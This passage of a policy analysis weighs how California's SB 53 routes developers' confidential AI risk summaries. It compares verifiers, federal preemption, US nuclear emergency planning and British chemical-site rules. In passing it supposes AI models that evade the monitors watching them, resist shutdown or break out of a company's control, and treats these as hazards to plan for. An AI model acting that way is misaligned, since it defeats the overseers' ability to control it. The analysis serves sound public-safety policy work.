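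The main objection is that some details would help attackers, and delaying publication would only partly address it. Developers often replace both a model and the monitor it evaded within a year. But a vulnerable pump controller may still be in use after that, since utilities keep such equipment for many years and are slow to patch it.

Advocates of publication could accept heavier redaction of such details and still get most of what they want. But publication can't replace a confidential reader, because the redacted lines are what a planner needs most. A professor who spots a weak argument in a published summary also can't make the developer's duty officer answer the phone. Whoever holds the full text, Cal OES could request a short publishable paragraph from each developer, which would provide some of the benefit of publication at little risk.

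### Have licensed verifiers read them and report to the state

Besides reading the summary, verifiers could go into the company, look at the logs and watch somebody try to shut a model down. The state would then get a report from people who had seen the evidence. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Governor-elect Becerra said that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety," and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, praised combining minimum standards set by government with independent checks on whether companies meet them.

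Verifiers depend on the goodwill of the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

There is good evidence that the pressure is real and that a state can reduce it. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and a suspicious number of the reported readings fell just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

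California's advisers suggested something similar in November. They want the state to license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or competence, and to consider assigning the evaluations itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in the governor's collection that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and who pays the verifiers. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that those decisions matter most.

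In the experiment, a second person with an instrument could measure the same chimney again. Nobody can yet recheck a judgment that a model is trustworthy in that way, so verifiers would do best checking plain facts about monitoring and shutdown. Verifiers also check developers against a standard, so their reports won't cover who outside the company could be hurt unless the standard does.

### Drop the duty, or leave it to Washington

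Some opponents of state AI laws have a stronger argument than paperwork, which is that an attack on a water system can start in one state and hit another, and the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons laboratories needed to assess it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Cato Institute), Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Sending summaries to more recipients also raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient had a 2 percent chance of losing a summary in a given year, the chance of a loss by at least one of three states would be nearly 6 percent.

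There is also a case for ending the summaries altogether. Koonin (2026), in the Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development*, argues that governments can regulate the use of AI inside their own countries, but that the usual methods work much less well on the worldwide race to develop stronger models. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, similarly argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the developers. On this argument, California should make every water utility practice running its pumps by hand, and should stop asking AI companies which controllers are vulnerable. The utilities ought to practice anyway, and the state would hold no secret summaries that could leak.

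The second argument has a weakness, which is that nobody can practice for everything. A utility with money for one drill a year would want to know which equipment to start with, and the developer may be the only one who knows. But the argument is stronger if the summaries turn out to be vague. If teams that read them do no better in exercises than teams that did not, the Legislature should take Howell's advice and spend the money on the utilities.

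The problem with waiting for the federal government is that it isn't collecting the information. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government has to rebuild its own expertise first. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner defended the voluntary approach, describing the Commerce Department's center as an "early alert system" that had already reached testing agreements with most frontier companies. But an alert system helps California only if someone passes the alerts on, and the center has stopped publishing even its ordinary findings.

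Congress may act. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto and sees an opening for light-touch rules. If Congress passes such rules, federal law might end up resembling the state laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared state approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

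California should be careful about the terms on which it defers to federal rules. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, even if, according to the text on CounselStack, that rule doesn't require reports to be sent to California. The state could therefore accept the federal rule and then learn about a breakout at a San Francisco company from the news. SB 53 has no equivalent clause for the summaries, so a federal law would have to cover them explicitly.

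### How nuclear power divides the work

The choice between a specialist and an emergency agency is an old one, and two industries solved it by using both.

Before 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated American reactors and also led federal emergency planning for the areas around them. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nearby counties had evacuation plans that reached about five miles from the plant, and over the following days officials had to improvise plans for ten and then twenty miles. In December, President Carter gave the lead for emergency planning outside nuclear plants to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

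The NRC still judges the reactor and the operator's own emergency plan. States and counties write the plans for the surrounding area, mainly within about ten miles of the plant, and FEMA judges those plans by watching people carry them out. At least every two years, the plant's staff act out an accident. State and county officials have to decide whether to evacuate the area, and they also have to sound the sirens, open reception centers and check people for contamination. FEMA's evaluators grade them against published criteria. If the evaluators find a fault serious enough to leave the public unprotected, the officials have to correct it and show that they have, normally within 120 days. FEMA reports its findings to the NRC, which can order the reactor to shut down if serious faults remain after four months.

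FEMA and the counties don't need to understand the reactor, because the operator classifies any emergency at one of four levels, which are the same at every plant and run from "unusual event" to "general emergency". The operator must be able to alert state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring a level, and the county plan lists what to do at each one. AI has no equivalent system. RAND found that developers' published safety frameworks don't share a consistent approach to escalation, so one company's "high" may be another's "moderate".

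The plant operators pay for FEMA's part through fees. The program has cost roughly $35 million a year, or about $650,000 for each of some 54 sites, not including what the counties spend.

The record includes some instructive failures:

- On Long Island, Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part. The company used its own employees in place of county officials in a 1986 exercise. FEMA's regional director resigned soon afterward, saying that his superiors had pressed him to remove an unfavorable finding from the report. The plant cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service.
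- At Indian Point, north of New York City, a 2003 review led by James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, found that the plans and drills were better at satisfying the rules than at protecting people. The state and the surrounding counties declined to certify the plans. FEMA approved them anyway that summer.
- By 2011 the drills had become so predictable that responders could expect a large release of radiation before the day was over. The NRC changed its rules to require more variety, including attacks on the plant and accidents with little or no release.

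At Shoreham, a county that thought the outside plan was hopeless could stop a finished reactor. A similar effect is hard to imagine under SB 53, because no water utility has that kind of power over an AI developer, and a bad grade on a utility's drill would give the developer no reason to change anything.

### How Britain divides it for chemical sites

Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules go further and make the generalist write the plan. The operator of a site that holds large amounts of dangerous substances must send a safety report to a specialist authority, which in England is normally the Health and Safety Executive working with the Environment Agency. The authority examines the report, tells the operator its conclusions and must stop the site from operating if the precautions there are seriously deficient. The operator reviews the report at least every five years,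 and sooner if something important changes.

Separately, the operator must give the local authority, usually a county or city council, the information it needs to write an emergency plan for the area around the site. The council consults the emergency services, the health service and the specialists, and must test the plan at least every three years. The specialists bill the operator for their time, and the council recovers from the operator what it spends on writing and testing the plan.

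The law is useful because it requires one document for specialists and another for emergency planners. A council emergency planner doesn't have to search a technical report for the consequences or rely on the specialists to forward it. If Texas had had a similar law, West Fertilizer would have had to give the McLennan County committee a description of what could happen to the neighborhood as well as a list of chemicals.

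Early on December 11, 2005, gasoline overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The vapor exploded with a force that surprised the experts, set more than 20 tanks alight and injured 43 people. Nobody died, largely because it was a Sunday. Losses came to about £1 billion. Safety assessments of such depots had treated a burning pool of fuel as the worst credible accident, so neither the specialists nor the outside planners had anticipated an explosion like this. The firefighters and police still responded well, with help from neighboring brigades, which is another argument for planning around effects instead of causes.

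A specialist reader would be more likely to catch a weak test or a missing safeguard. But California could fail to foresee the AI accident that happens, so it would still need general plans for accidents that nobody had assessed.

### What the governor's order and recommendations would change

In his September order, Newsom assigned the recommendations to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology, purchasing and personnel departments, and gave Cal OES only a consulting role. The Government Operations Agency has until May 1, 2027, to post the criteria for independent verifiers, and until December 1, 2027, to set up the work on AI auditors. Even if the first applicants are ready, licensed verifiers are unlikely to be reviewing much before the second half of 2027.

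The order also raised the question of whether outsiders should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and "risk assessments" that companies must file. "Risk assessments" plausibly includes the internal-use summary, because it is the only routine risk document that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state in confidence. Verifying the summary would help Cal OES more than any other change on the list, because its staff could then spend their time on consequences instead of checking whether the summary is accurate.

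Most of the November recommendations would give Cal OES more to do or more to coordinate. Companies would report more kinds of incident within 48 hours, so staff would have to be on call on nights and weekends to read the reports. Developers would disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development, a figure that a generalist agency will struggle to interpret. Someone would have to judge the evidence at short notice to use the shutdown authority, which the Governor of California described as a power of "the state" without naming the office that would use it. AVERI welcomed a proposal to treat any company that spends heavily on AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue, which would increase the number of companies that have to file.

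None of the recommendations that Lost Coast Outpost listed would move the summaries out of Cal OES. The most likely result is that the Government Operations Agency and the verifiers it licenses hold the best evidence about a model, Cal OES holds the summaries, and neither office sees what the other has. SB 53's sharing clause makes this worse by leaving the summaries out. Adding them would take a few words and would be worth doing whichever of the larger proposals pass.

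A bill that legislators introduce this December and the new governor signs next fall would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house pass it as an urgency measure. AVERI has asked Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already has.

### A division for California

The nuclear and British systems both keep the emergency agency and add a specialist. California could do the same.

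| Task | US nuclear power | British chemical sites | SB 53 now | A possible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the hazard | NRC | Health and Safety Executive with the Environment Agency | The developer | A small state office, helped by verifiers that the state assigns |
| Plan for the effects outside | States and counties | Local council | No one has to | Cal OES, with counties and utilities |
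| Test the outside plan | FEMA grades an exercise at least every two years | Council tests it at least every three years | No requirement | Cal OES runs an exercise every two years, with outside graders |
| Pay | Plant operators | Site operators | Taxpayers | Large frontier developers |
| Force a correction | NRC can shut the reactor | Specialists can stop the site from operating | Only a lawsuit by the Attorney General | Whatever powers the Legislature adds |

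Each developer would send its full summary to both offices, with a separate page for Cal OES on who could be hurt, how fast, and whom to call. The specialists would tell Cal OES whether they found that page credible. They would also need to agree with the developers on a few common alert levels, so that a utility could write its response to each one in advance.

The specialist office doesn't exist yet, so moving the summaries out of Cal OES now would leave them with no reader. Until the office exists, Cal OES should keep them and hire outside experts by the hour. The two offices would also need to agree on which of them acts on a filing, which nobody had done in West, Texas. If the specialists assume that Cal OES will warn the utilities, and Cal OES assumes that the specialists would have called if the filing mattered, the utilities will get no warning. A written rule that one named official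 decides on each warning, and records why, would make this less likely.

California will also get a rough comparison. From January 2028, the same developers will send similar summaries to emergency agencies in California and Illinois and to a financial regulator in New York. Legislators could ask all three offices for the same counts each year, such as how many questions they sent, errors they found and plans they changed. The comparison won't settle which kind of body should receive the summaries, because it covers only three offices with different budgets. But if New York's bank examiners find mistakes that both emergency agencies missed, or if only the emergency agencies ever warn a utility, California would learn which part of the job each kind of office neglects.
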